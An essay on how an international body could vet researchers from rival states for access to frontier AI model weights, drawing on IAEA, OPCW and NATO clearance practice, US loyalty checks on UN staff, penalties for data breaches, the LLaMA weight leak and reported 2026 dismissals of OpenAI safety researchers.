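Neither the IAEA nor the OPCW requires inspectors to hold a clearance from their own governments. Both recruit internationally, check qualifications as an employer would, and bind their staff to secrecy. IAEA officials may not take instructions from any government or disclose industrial secrets they learn on duty. OPCW staff sign individual secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years afterwards. Governments have sometimes tried to vet their own nationals in international posts, as the United States did with American staff of the UN in the 1950s.

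The inspected state is protected mainly by its right to refuse inspectors. Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement for states without nuclear weapons, the Director General sends the state each proposed inspector's name, nationality, grade and qualifications. The state should reply within 30 days, and an inspector cannot work there until it agrees. It can also object later to an inspector it has already accepted. The agency then proposes someone else. If repeated refusals obstruct inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 states. Under the Additional Protocol, a voluntary extension that gives the agency wider access, inspectors instead count as accepted unless the state rejects them within three months.

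The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the OPCW enforces, also makes acceptance of inspectors the default. The OPCW sends every member state a list of proposed inspectors, and each one counts as accepted unless a state objects in writing within 30 days of acknowledging the list. The state doesn't have to give a reason, and its objection keeps the inspector out of that state only. A state can also object later, but the objection takes effect only after 30 days, and a state that has received notice of an inspection can't remove anyone from that team. If refusals leave too few inspectors, the Director-General can take the problem to the OPCW's executive council. The convention has a similar rule for office staff, under which the OPCW must tell a state at least 30 days before an employee gets access to confidential information about it.

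States have good reason to want such a power. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM, the UN commission then inspecting Iraq's weapons programmes, to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Because an inspected state can't investigate a foreign inspector's finances or friends, and the organisation sending the inspector has no intelligence service, refusal is the only precaution the state itself controls.

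Both organisations also restrict what accepted inspectors see. In the early 1980s the Urenco countries and other centrifuge owners agreed with the IAEA on how to inspect enrichment plants. Inspectors can enter the centrifuge halls at short notice, but only a limited number of times and along agreed routes, so they can confirm what the plant is producing without studying the machines. If an OPCW member demands a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, the inspected state can cover equipment, log off computers and put away papers, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion by other means. No state requested one of these inspections in the convention's first 25 years, so the compromise is untested.

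### Iran's objections since 2023

Iran has used its right to object more conspicuously than any other state. In January 2007, a month after the UN Security Council imposed sanctions, it barred 38 inspectors. The IAEA said it still had enough designated inspectors to do its work in Iran.

In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several IAEA inspectors, having recently removed another. Rafael Grossi, who heads the agency, called the decision "disproportionate and unprecedented" in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran* (Grossi, 2023), but acknowledged that the safeguards agreement formally permitted it. He said the group included experts with "unique knowledge in enrichment technology" and that Iran had effectively removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors.

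States had barred large numbers of inspectors before, but the 2023 refusals did harm because of who was barred. Only a few inspectors understand centrifuge plants really well, so a state can do more damage by refusing a handful of specialists than by refusing dozens of generalists. However, the account of the barred inspectors' expertise, including in the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*, rests on the word of Grossi, who is an interested party.

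Iran's foreign ministry described the exclusion of IAEA inspectors as retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023). Because states don't have to give reasons for refusing inspectors, the procedure gave the agency no way to distinguish a security concern from a reprisal. The agency couldn't have blocked the refusal even if Iran had admitted having no security concern.

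Two months later Grossi called the barring a "very serious blow" to the agency's work, according to Reuters' *Iran's barring of inspectors is serious blow to IAEA's work, Grossi says* (2023). The Board of Governors took no action at that meeting. In June 2024 the Board passed a resolution calling on Iran to reverse the withdrawals, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The same month, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, told Grossi that Iran's position was "unchanged" and would stay so.

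In November 2024 Iran offered to consider accepting four other experienced inspectors, which Grossi welcomed in his statement to the Board (IAEA (2024)). But a joint statement by Western governments, published as the UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2024), noted that Iran still hadn't agreed to take back the people it had excluded. In February 2025 the agency reported that Iran had still not reversed its decision. After fourteen months, referral to the Board, the only remedy in the standard agreement, had produced only the offer to consider four replacements.

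Israel then attacked Iran in June 2025, and the United States later bombed three nuclear sites. By the end of the month the agency had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with it (IAEA, 2025). Iran and the agency agreed on a new framework in September. By November inspectors had visited facilities that the attacks had not hit, according to TRT World's *UN nuclear inspectors return to Iran as watchdog urges deeper cooperation* (2025).

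In June 2026, after another war, Iran repeated that it would not let the IAEA inspect its bombed nuclear sites (The Straits Times, *Iran says UN watchdog will not be allowed to inspect bombed nuclear sites*). Iran has also declined, for now, to discuss resuming inspections, and inspectors have recently been able to visit only the Bushehr power station, according to an IAEA report described in Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Iran gegen Wiederaufnahme von Inspektionen*.

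The objection rule did not cause this collapse, since a state that wants no inspections can stop them without objecting to any particular inspector. The 2023 case is better evidence of what happens when a state still admits inspectors but uses a formal right to weaken their work. The IAEA accused Iran of breaching other obligations in the same period, but the withdrawals themselves broke no rule. The agency kept inspecting for nearly two years without some of the people best able to notice a problem.

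### What depends on an alliance

| | NATO | EU institutions | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who investigates | The person's own state | The person's own state | The agency, as an employer; each inspected state can make its own inquiries | The organisation, as an employer; each inspected state can make its own inquiries |
| Who decides | The home state grants the clearance, and the NATO body authorises access | The institution, which can't overrule the home state's refusal | The agency, with the inspected state's consent | The organisation, unless the inspected state objects |
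| Who may object | The home state | The home state | The inspected state, at any time | The inspected state, but not once it has notice of an inspection |
| What the person sees | Documents up to the approved level that the job requires | Documents up to the approved level that the job requires | Nuclear material, records and agreed parts of a site | Declared chemicals, records and agreed parts of a site |

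Home-state vouching depends on an alliance because the states involved must agree on whom they are looking for, and better paperwork can't create that agreement. NATO's criteria include whether a person has associated with foreign nations that may threaten the alliance, and the allies broadly agree on which nations those are. American and Chinese officials could never apply that criterion together, because each side would count the other as a threat. A Chinese clearance would be evidence that a researcher was loyal to China, which is close to the opposite of what American officials want to establish.

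An organisation that included rival governments would lack several features that support clearance in NATO and the EU. A NATO member can prosecute a cleared foreigner who serves in its own forces, whereas international officials generally have immunity for their official acts. EU states must help one another search records, and they let assessors inspect their security arrangements. Rival governments might exchange criminal records on request, but they would be unlikely to reveal what their intelligence services knew about one of their own citizens. Full sharing of a design, as at Urenco, has required an even closer group than NATO.

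Other features have survived among governments that distrust one another. States receive the names in advance and can refuse a person without having to prove anything, and the organisation can offer a replacement. Staff promise secrecy to the organisation rather than to a government, and the host limits what they can see. States have let foreigners into nuclear and chemical plants on these terms for decades. The OPCW's bar on last-minute objections is also useful because it stops a state from removing an expert just before she arrives, though it wouldn't have prevented what Iran did in 2023.

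These arrangements work partly because inspectors have a narrow task. They can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium without learning how to build a centrifuge. A researcher who only sends prompts to an AI model would be in a similar position, and perhaps so would one who receives selected activations through an interface. A researcher who has to open the weights or retrain the model would be much closer to an engineer at Urenco, and none of the arrangements among rivals gives its staff that kind of access.

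## National objections, staff independence and the options for an AI research body

A body that let researchers from rival states study a model's weights would have to protect the model from its staff and keep governments from influencing them. Article 100 of the United Nations Charter forbids UN staff to seek or receive instructions from any government, and commits member states not to try to influence them. Many other international organisations have similar rules.

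Clearance can undermine this independence even if no one gives an instruction. A staff member whose job depends on a government's approval may soften a report that would embarrass that government, for fear of losing her career. But governments have good reasons to want a say in who is cleared. They hold most of the records that would expose a spy, and they would be harmed if a rival obtained the weights. The United States and the UN agencies fought over this issue from the early 1950s until 1986.

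### American loyalty checks on UN staff

In 1952 a US Senate subcommittee questioned American staff at the UN about communism. Some refused to answer, citing their constitutional right not to incriminate themselves, and the Secretary-General, Trygve Lie, dismissed a number of them. A commission of jurists advised him not to employ Americans he had reasonable grounds to suspect of espionage or subversion against the United States, and advised the US government to give him the information he needed to decide.

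President Truman set up a procedure for this on 9 January 1953. The text in the Office of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 10422* (1953), which includes later amendments, sets out these steps:

1. The Secretary-General sends the State Department the name of each American he employs or is considering.
2. Officials search the files of the FBI and other agencies.
3. If they find anything "derogatory", the FBI carries out a full investigation.
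4. A Loyalty Board offers the person a hearing and decides whether there is "reasonable doubt" about their loyalty to the US government.
5. The Secretary of State sends the Board's opinion to the Secretary-General.

The Board's opinion was only advisory, and the order's preamble recognised the Secretary-General's sole responsibility for choosing staff. But the Board could withhold its reasons on security grounds and pass on damaging information before the person had a hearing. The order also allowed other international organisations to join by agreement.

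The International Court of Justice's *Judgments of the Administrative Tribunal of the ILO* (1956) describes the case of Peter Duberg, an American who had worked since 1949 at UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency in Paris. UNESCO had renewed his fixed-term contract until the end of 1954. In February 1953 the American representative to UNESCO sent him a questionnaire under the order, and a year later the Loyalty Board sent him another. He answered neither. In June 1954 the Board invited him to a hearing at the American embassy in Paris, and he refused on grounds of conscience.

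A week before Duberg announced his refusal, UNESCO's Director-General, Luther Evans, had promised one-year renewals to all professional staff whose contracts were about to expire, if UNESCO needed their work and they met its standards of efficiency, competence and integrity. In August Evans told Duberg that his contract would not be renewed. Nobody disputed Duberg's competence or efficiency. Evans wrote that by staying away from the hearing Duberg had passed up a chance to dispel suspicion, and that this was not "consistent with the high standards of integrity" that UNESCO required.

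A majority of UNESCO's internal appeals board sided with Duberg, but Evans would not change his decision. Duberg then took the case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organisation (ILO), which hears staff complaints for several agencies. The tribunal ruled for him in April 1955 and awarded him compensation. It also ruled for three colleagues in the same position.

UNESCO's Executive Board asked the International Court of Justice to declare the judgments invalid. UNESCO argued that a fixed-term contract ends automatically, so the tribunal had no power to hear a complaint about non-renewal. In October 1956 the Court rejected this by ten votes to three, and the judgments stood. It found that UN agencies had often treated people on such contracts as entitled to be considered for further employment, and that a general promise like the one Evans had made could reasonably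 be regarded as binding.

UNESCO had also asked whether the tribunal could rule on the attitude a Director-General should take to a member state's policy. The Court declined to answer, because the special procedure UNESCO had used covered only the tribunal's jurisdiction and serious procedural faults. So the opinion protected the staff's right to an independent tribunal but did not settle how far an organisation may cooperate with a government's loyalty checks. Two years earlier, in a case about the dismissed UN staff, the Court had similarly advised that the General Assembly could not refuse to pay compensation the UN's own tribunal had awarded.

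These rulings helped only people who already had jobs. The Court noted that rejected outside applicants can't go to the tribunal, and the loyalty checks probably affected applicants most. According to testimony to Congress quoted in *Hinton v. Devine* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, 1986), only one person had been dismissed on loyalty grounds by 1963, but the witness added, "In many instances they determine not to select for that particular reason."

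### The order in the American courts

Applicants eventually ended the programme by suing in the United States. In 1970, the government cleared David Ozonoff, a doctor, after a full FBI investigation before a six-month job with the World Health Organization (WHO). When he applied again, American officials told him he needed a new clearance, and the WHO would not consider him without one. In *Ozonoff v. Berzak* (1984), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court in Boston, ruled that the order violated the constitutional protection of free speech as applied to WHO applicants, because vaguely defined political advocacy could count against them. The judges also thought the government had less reason to check the loyalty of a doctor fighting disease for an international body than that of a worker in a defence plant.

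William Hinton, an American farmer and the author of several books on China, advised the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) on a grassland project in Inner Mongolia. The US government cleared him in 1980, 1981 and 1982. In 1983 the clearance did not come, and the FAO told him it could not complete his appointment without the clearance report. He returned to the project as an employee of the Chinese government. The delay lasted about twenty months, and the clearance arrived in April 1984, eight days after a conference before the judge in his lawsuit.

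The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania struck down the whole order in April 1986. The judge objected that nobody could tell what counted as "derogatory" information and that the checks covered every job, however harmless. *U.S. Loyalty Program for Certain UN Employees Declared Unconstitutional* (Roy, 1986) reports that the court also barred the government from advising any international organisation about the loyalty of Hinton "or any other United States citizen". The government later moved to drop its appeal.

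Neither court decided whether the president has any power to vet Americans for international jobs, so a narrower scheme might survive. Posts with access to frontier weights are much easier to call sensitive than a grassland consultancy. A new scheme would still have to deal with the kind of delay Hinton faced. The FAO was free to hire him whatever the Loyalty Board thought, but it waited for the report, so the government could block an appointment by doing nothing.

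### How objections add up

In the American programme, one government checked its own citizens. In a body with rival members, each state would probably want the right to refuse other states' citizens, as states can already refuse nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors.

Suppose the body has 20 member countries, and any of the 19 besides a candidate's own can exclude that candidate. If each objects with probability *p*, independently of the rest, the share of candidates who face no objection is (1 − *p*)¹⁹. The objection rates in this table are invented for illustration.

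| Share of candidates who get through | Each state objects to 2% | Each state objects to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| One objection excludes a candidate | 68% | 38% |
| Two objections exclude a candidate | 95% | 75% |
| One objection excludes, and states review everyone again each year, for five reviews in all | 15% | Less than 1% |

Even if each state objected to very few people, together they would exclude a large share of the candidates. Letting states object again later, as they can with nuclear inspectors, could be worse still. The last row overstates the losses, because real governments wouldn't make a fresh random decision about each person every year, but staff would know that any of 19 governments could end their jobs at any time.

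Real objections would not be random, because a government's worries depend mostly on where a candidate comes from and which state could put pressure on her. Allies share intelligence and would often object to the same people. Governments also retaliate, so if the United States refused a Chinese researcher, China would probably refuse an American.

Objections that cluster on a few nationalities exclude fewer candidates overall, but they can leave the body with no staff from those countries. Suppose each of the 20 members puts forward 50 candidates, and states object in 2% of their reviews of other members' candidates, which produces 380 objections. If the objections are random, they exclude about 319 of the 1,000 candidates, spread across the membership. If they all fall on the 100 candidates from two rival powers, the body can hire the other 900, but it has nobody from the two countries whose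 models it may most need to study.

Requiring a second state to support each objection would filter out eccentric refusals. It would do little about blocs, because allies would usually support each other's objections. Requiring the second state to come from outside the first state's alliance would address that. The body could also give each member a small annual quota of unexplained refusals and require evidence for any more. That would prevent mass exclusions, but a few refusals could still do serious harm. Iran seriously damaged the IAEA's work by removing only a few enrichment specialists.

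### Home-state clearance that every member accepts

The body has several other ways to decide whom to admit. To compare them, suppose that its members include the United States and China, and that it runs a research enclave containing a frontier model. One applicant, Lin, is a Chinese citizen with a doctorate from Beijing and two years' experience at a university in Zurich. She studies whether the reasoning a model writes down matches the computations behind its answers. She needs to read the model's activations and, for some experiments, alter the model. Her parents live in Wuhan, and she has declared that one of her former supervisors has had military funding.

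The cheapest system would be NATO's, in which each state investigates its own citizens and the others accept the result. Under this system, China would investigate Lin, and the other states would accept its certificate as grounds for giving her access.

American officials would not accept that certificate, since Chinese intelligence could make sure that its own recruits passed. Supporters could reply that the other members need the home state only for facts it is best placed to confirm, such as the researcher's identity, criminal record and past employers. This is a sensible use of home governments, but somebody else would still have to decide whether to admit her.

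This option also gives staff the least independence. If Lin published a finding that embarrassed a Chinese developer, Beijing could withdraw her certificate. A Chinese critic of the government would probably never get one.

### Clearance by the host state

The country that hosts the enclave already controls visas, and its police can arrest anyone who steals from the enclave. It could also vet every researcher to the same standard, so researchers would no longer depend on their home governments for clearance.

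But one member would then control the staffing of a body that belonged to all its members, and that member's intelligence service would hold a file on every researcher. If the United States were the host and applied its clearance rules, Lin would almost certainly fail, because she isn't American and her closest relatives live in China. China would be unlikely to keep funding a body that turned away Chinese researchers.

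The members could choose a host that none of them regards as a rival, and limit its check to a published list of disqualifying facts. The host would have to give the body its reasons for any refusal, and the applicant could appeal. A small neutral country would probably admit Lin, but its approval wouldn't mean much, because it would have few sources in China and might have approved her only because it found nothing. It might also ask a larger country's intelligence service about her, which would give that country a hidden veto.

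### The body's own vetting office

A vetting office that answers only to the body would fit Article 100 best. It would confirm Lin's degrees, speak to her colleagues in Zurich, ask who funded her research and question her about her supervisor's military grant. If it later decided to remove her, she could challenge the decision before a staff tribunal, as Duberg did.

The office would have no access to intelligence files, so it would be unlikely to discover that an applicant worked for a foreign intelligence service. The IAEA and the OPCW manage without such files partly because their inspectors see so little, and someone who can copy model weights is a much greater risk than those inspectors.

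Member states could tell the office what they know. They would be reluctant to share secret sources with an office that employed their rivals' citizens, but they could give it a short warning, which is roughly what the American loyalty programme did. To stop these warnings turning into vetoes, the body could adopt rules that the programme lacked:

- The office treats a warning as a reason to investigate, and makes its own decision.
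- It tells the applicant the substance of the warning and lets her answer before it decides.
- If a state hasn't replied within, say, 60 days, the office goes ahead.
- Rejected applicants, as well as staff, can appeal.

Some states would refuse to let an applicant see any of the evidence against her. The office could then offer her a lower level of access instead of rejecting her. Under these rules Lin would probably get in, perhaps with limits on which files she could open. A well-trained spy with an equally good record would probably get in too, so this design is safe only if the enclave prevents most thefts.

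### Membership for allies only

Allies could accept one another's clearances and might even share model weights, as the Urenco countries share centrifuge designs. Lin could not apply, but a Chinese-born colleague who had become a French citizen could. Investigators would probably look more closely at the colleague's family.

Leaving China out would make staffing easier, but the body could no longer reassure the United States about Chinese models or China about American ones. It would also lose many good researchers, since many of the field's leading authors trained in China. Supporters of leaving China out could argue that ten countries whose researchers can inspect the weights would learn more than twenty whose researchers can only send prompts. The ten could publish their safety results for everyone, including Lin.

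That argument seems right for a laboratory that studies its own members' models. It fails for a body meant to check that rival states are keeping an agreement, because China would have no reason to trust inspectors from an alliance it couldn't join. Even an alliance needs strong internal controls. Herman Simm passed NATO secrets to Russia, and A. Q. Khan stole centrifuge designs from Urenco.

### Few people near the weights, and two keys

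The fifth design reduces how much anyone has to trust Lin. After ordinary checks on their identity, qualifications and funding, most researchers would work through interfaces that return selected activations. Only a few custodians could access the weights. Copying the weights, changing the security software or creating an editable version of the model would require two custodians from rival states, such as the United States and China. Rivals have a reason to check each other's requests carefully, while colleagues under an ordinary two-person rule may approve them out of friendship or habit.

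Lin would spend most of her time reading activations through the interface. When she needed to alter the model, the two custodians would create a separate copy inside the enclave and destroy it when she had finished. She could do nearly all her research without anyone having to judge her loyalty. The US government would have much less to fear from her work, though it might still object to her.

A custodian could halt the work by refusing to approve anything. To limit this, a third custodian from a neutral state could break ties over routine research, but never over copying weights out of the enclave. Any custodian could still stop an action that looked dangerous.

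Collusion between custodians is harder to prevent. If the body had built the model itself, both governments might want it, and their custodians could agree to take a copy each. Tamper-resistant hardware that never releases the weights would prevent this better than any choice of custodians. But the hardware would not stop a Chinese custodian from learning, over several years, how an American model was built and protected. An American developer might find that unacceptable, and Washington could refuse to license the model's export to the body. Hiding the training methods from the custodians would reduce the risk but not remove it.

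In the Hinton case, the government's lawyers argued that an organisation that assigned someone like Hinton to a "balanced" team would wrongly assume that he represented American interests. The court rejected this as an attempt to screen people by their political views. But the two-key system works only if the American custodian acts as a check on the Chinese one, so each government would insist on choosing its own custodian.

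The best option is probably for the custodians of the model weights to be openly national representatives, whom their own governments clear and instruct, and who have no part in the research. The body's own office would vet the researchers, who would be international staff whom no single government could remove. This arrangement seems the most workable for a body that includes both the United States and China. It gives governments control over the weights, which they care about most, and much less influence over the findings.

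### What a proposal for an AI agreement provides

Governments could face these choices if they agreed to limit AI development and wanted to check that others were complying. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check, from rewards for whistleblowers to reviews of AI companies' code. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, and his paper builds on a draft international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence that he and colleagues published in 2025.

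In the draft agreement, representatives of certain signatory countries staff a technical body that checks compliance. Scher leaves the body's design open because he considers it a political question, though he notes that the design affects security and whether governments will accept the methods. Unlike international officials, representatives may take instructions from their governments. They would suit the custodians' job, but their findings would carry less weight because each accusation would seem to come from the accuser's government.

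One of Scher's methods would place full-time auditors inside companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. His precedent is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed resident inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Those inspectors work for an American agency at American plants, so the precedent doesn't show how a Chinese auditor could work at OpenAI. She might learn far more there than Lin would through an interface. Scher describes where the auditors would work and what they would look for, but not who would vet them or whether the company's government could refuse them.

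A right of refusal could do a lot of damage because few people could do the job. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier AI. Auditors able to recognise forbidden research would have to come largely from this group, and many would have worked for the company they were auditing or one of its competitors. The cooling-off periods that Charnock and Williams's group suggest for evaluators would leave even fewer candidates.

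Some of the other methods would reduce the need to trust inspectors. An AI system could review a company's code and tell the inspectors only that a particular program broke the rules, not how it worked. Inspectors of any nationality would then learn few trade secrets. Scher acknowledges that they would need to know that the review had covered everything it should and that nobody had manipulated the reviewing system. Both checks would require a few people with deep access to the company's systems, and those people would still need vetting.

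Scher also suggests that inspectors interview researchers, and that the researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. That would put the government in the room with the person most likely to know about its secret projects. Elsewhere he recommends anonymous channels for whistleblowers and asylum for their families, which suggests he expects some governments to retaliate. An observer from a neutral state could protect the researcher from an abusive interviewer without reporting her answers to her government.

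## Penalties for breaches and who can impose them

Any scheme that gives researchers access to frontier models needs penalties for breaking its rules. Statistical agencies have a graded set of penalties, so they can treat a careless email differently from a theft. AI developers mostly have only the two extremes, which are ending a researcher's visit and going to court.

### Six sanctions, from retraining to prosecution

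Suppose a visiting researcher sends herself a chart before the output reviewers have checked it. In a fully developed scheme, she could face any of these sanctions, depending on what the chart contained and whether she had done it before:

1. Retraining. She repeats the course on the site's rules. Her employer or the developer can require this, and it suits honest mistakes.
2. Suspension. The developer closes her account while someone investigates.
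3. Loss of accreditation. The accrediting body removes her from its register, so that every site turns her away.
4. Exclusion of her institution. The site refuses everyone from her organisation until it has corrected the problem.
5. A civil suit. The developer sues her or her employer for breach of contract or misuse of trade secrets, and a court can award damages or order her to hand back files.
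6. Prosecution. A public prosecutor charges her with a crime, and a court can send her to prison.

British research-data schemes publish rules for much of this scale. The UK Data Service, which distributes research data to universities, lists penalties for ordinary and highly sensitive data in separate tables. ADRN (2015), a former network for research on government records, promised to involve the privacy regulator whenever a researcher broke the law. Under the Digital Economy Act 2017, the UK Statistics Authority can withdraw accreditation but must publish its grounds for doing so, which must include disregard of the official code of practice.

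AI evaluators face no mid-range penalties because no public body accredits them, so none can strike them off. California may change this. CNBC (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills in September, one setting up a framework for independent verification organisations and the other a state register of AI auditors. A regulator can revoke a licence or remove an auditor from a register.

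Excluding a whole institution works well on universities, which have many researchers and a security office that can discipline them. It would work less well on AI evaluators such as METR, which has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC, and does work that few other organisations can do. A developer that shut METR out over one person's mistake would lose much of the outside scrutiny it receives, so whichever body reviews suspensions should also have to approve any lasting exclusion.

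Civil suits have a different weakness. A court can order a researcher or a small nonprofit to pay for the loss of a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, but neither will have the money.

### The maximum penalties

The criminal laws differ greatly in what a prosecutor has to prove. Under the Digital Economy Act, it is a crime for researchers to disclose information that identifies a person if they know the disclosure is unlawful or are reckless about it. The census penalty, given in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Title 13*, applies to current and former staff and researchers. The Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* (2025) notes that the general federal law on fines may override the census penalty's low maximum fine.

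Neither law covers model weights, but trade-secret laws do if the developer has kept them secret. The U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* and the section after it set the American penalties, and the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2014) gives the maximum fine for an individual who steals a trade secret. The British equivalents are in the *National Security Act 2023*.

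| Law | Conduct | Longest prison term | Largest fine for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Economy Act 2017 (UK) | Disclosing research data that identifies someone | 2 years | No fixed limit |
| Title 13 (US) | Disclosing confidential census information | 5 years | $5,000, possibly more under general law |
| Trade-secret theft (US) | Taking a secret for someone else's economic benefit, knowing it will harm the owner | 10 years | $250,000 |
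| Economic espionage (US) | Taking a secret, intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government | 15 years | $5 million |
| National Security Act 2023, trade secrets (UK) | Obtaining or disclosing a secret without authority, with a link to a foreign power | 14 years | No fixed limit |
| National Security Act 2023, protected information (UK) | Obtaining or disclosing restricted information for a purpose harmful to the UK, with a link to a foreign power | Life | No fixed limit |

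An organisation that steals secrets can face much larger fines. The American maximum for economic espionage is $10 million or three times the value of the secret to the thief, whichever is greater, and that value includes the research costs the thief avoided. A company that saved $500 million by stealing a model could in theory be fined $1.5 billion.

Both countries' laws also reach some conduct abroad. The British trade-secrets offence covers a theft committed entirely overseas if a British person or company holds the secret. If a researcher copies weights in London and hands them over abroad, part of the theft took place in Britain, so the holder doesn't have to be British.

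The heaviest penalties depend on a foreign connection, so they may not apply to someone who posts stolen weights online because he believes models should be free to all. American prosecutors could charge him with the ordinary theft offence, but they would have to prove that he intended someone else to benefit economically. He could also face a civil suit or charges for misusing the computer system.

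### How often schemes find breaches

Neither the British accreditation scheme nor the Census Bureau appears to publish a regular count of researchers it has punished. The best evidence on breaches comes from health data. An investigation by the medical journal *The BMJ*, summarised in Medical Xpress (2022), found that hundreds of organisations had broken agreements on sharing patient data over seven years. Audits by NHS Digital, the agency that supplied the data, had found "high risk" breaches at the drug company GSK and at Imperial College London, among others. Virgin Care, a private health company, kept auditors out for several weeks. The breaches went unpunished, according to the headline on the findings.

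A high-risk breach in these audits meant that an organisation was handling data outside its contract, not necessarily that patients' records had leaked. Auditing brought these breaches to light, so if a scheme records none, its researchers may be careful or the scheme may not be auditing them.

UK Biobank, a large store of British volunteers' health and genetic data, suspended everyone's access to its research platform after volunteers' data turned up for sale on Alibaba, a Chinese retail platform. PHG Foundation's *What the UK Biobank data exposure should mean for the Health Data Research Service* describes the incident, and according to Becaris Publishing, somebody had originally obtained the data through legitimate channels. During the suspension, UK Biobank added security measures, including a limit on the size of files that researchers could export. Suspending access was a reasonable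 way to stop further losses, but it also penalised thousands of researchers who had done nothing wrong.

All these organisations had let data leave their own systems or let researchers export large files. A research enclave that keeps the model inside should have fewer breaches of this kind and better records of any that occur.

### The LLaMA leak and the limits of deterrence

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan to a copy that anyone could download from a file-sharing network. The source was presumably someone Meta had approved, or someone who had got the files from an approved person.

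Meta sent copyright notices to websites that hosted copies of its leaked LLaMA models or tools for downloading them, but it couldn't remove copies people had already downloaded. It said it would go on sharing the models with approved researchers. In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta to ask how the leak had happened. Meta has never publicly identified a leaker or announced a penalty. In July it released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

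The case is an imperfect guide because Meta changed its policy, and a company that is about to give its models away has little reason to look for a leaker. Meta would have struggled to find one anyway, because if everyone receives the same file, a stolen copy does not show whose it was.

A developer can make a leak easier to trace by giving each recipient a slightly different copy of the model, marked with a hidden pattern called a watermark. After a Mistral model leaked in January 2024, the company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said the copy was watermarked. No lawsuit became public. A thief who expects a watermark can try to remove it by altering the model's weights slightly or by comparing two recipients' copies.

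Even a certain conviction wouldn't undo the harm of stolen weights, so penalties can only work by deterring theft. Britain sentenced Klaus Fuchs to 14 years in March 1950, six months after the Soviet Union had tested a bomb based on the design he passed on. Penalties should deter an employee who is tempted to sell secrets but wants to keep living in California, though they will do much less to deter an agent whose government has promised to bring her home.

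The enclave can deter breaches better by making detection more likely. If only four people can open the weights and a log records each time they do, an investigator starts with four suspects. Knowing that someone reads the log every day would probably deter those four people more than an increase in the maximum sentence from 15 years to 30.

### OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026

Companies can also penalise employees whose job is to talk to evaluators. According to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 1 October 2026 that it had dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang.

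The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the most detailed account. On 1 September The Information, a news site, reported that OpenAI's latest model used a technique that revealed less of its reasoning. To find the source, OpenAI's security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who was then chief scientist at Redwood Research. OpenAI dismissed all three a week later.

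Greenblatt was one of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigation. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026), he added, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He told the Journal that OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about a proposal for keeping models' reasoning visible, and that he had removed company secrets from the version he shared.

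Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly opening an executive's email, which she could still access because of earlier work. She says she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year before. All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies being the source of The Information's story.

OpenAI says it dismissed the three safety researchers for breaking "clear policies on handling sensitive information", not for raising safety concerns. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said the investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had described. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.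 KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the three broke its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

The published evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI has not said what information it believes the three mishandled, and says it generally keeps employment matters private. The researchers can't easily prove they shared nothing, partly because some of the messages have disappeared. Using disappearing messages is consistent with hiding a leak, but Korbak calls it ordinary security practice in Silicon Valley. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

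The dismissals can frighten other staff whether or not OpenAI was justified. In a post that CNBC quotes, Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their phones for messages to evaluators. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the fear would be rational, since nobody outside the company knows which conduct led to the three dismissals. Embedded evaluators need staff who will speak frankly to them. The lawmakers' letter cites a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring of new models months before the Hugging Face attack.

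OpenAI could have reduced the damage without revealing any secrets by privately giving the three researchers written reasons. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes their request that the company clearly state how employees may work with outside safety groups. Anthropic has published a rule of this kind. The Journal reports that under Anthropic's October agreement with METR, employees should share information with METR's staff, except for categories the company considers especially likely to leak, such as model architectures.

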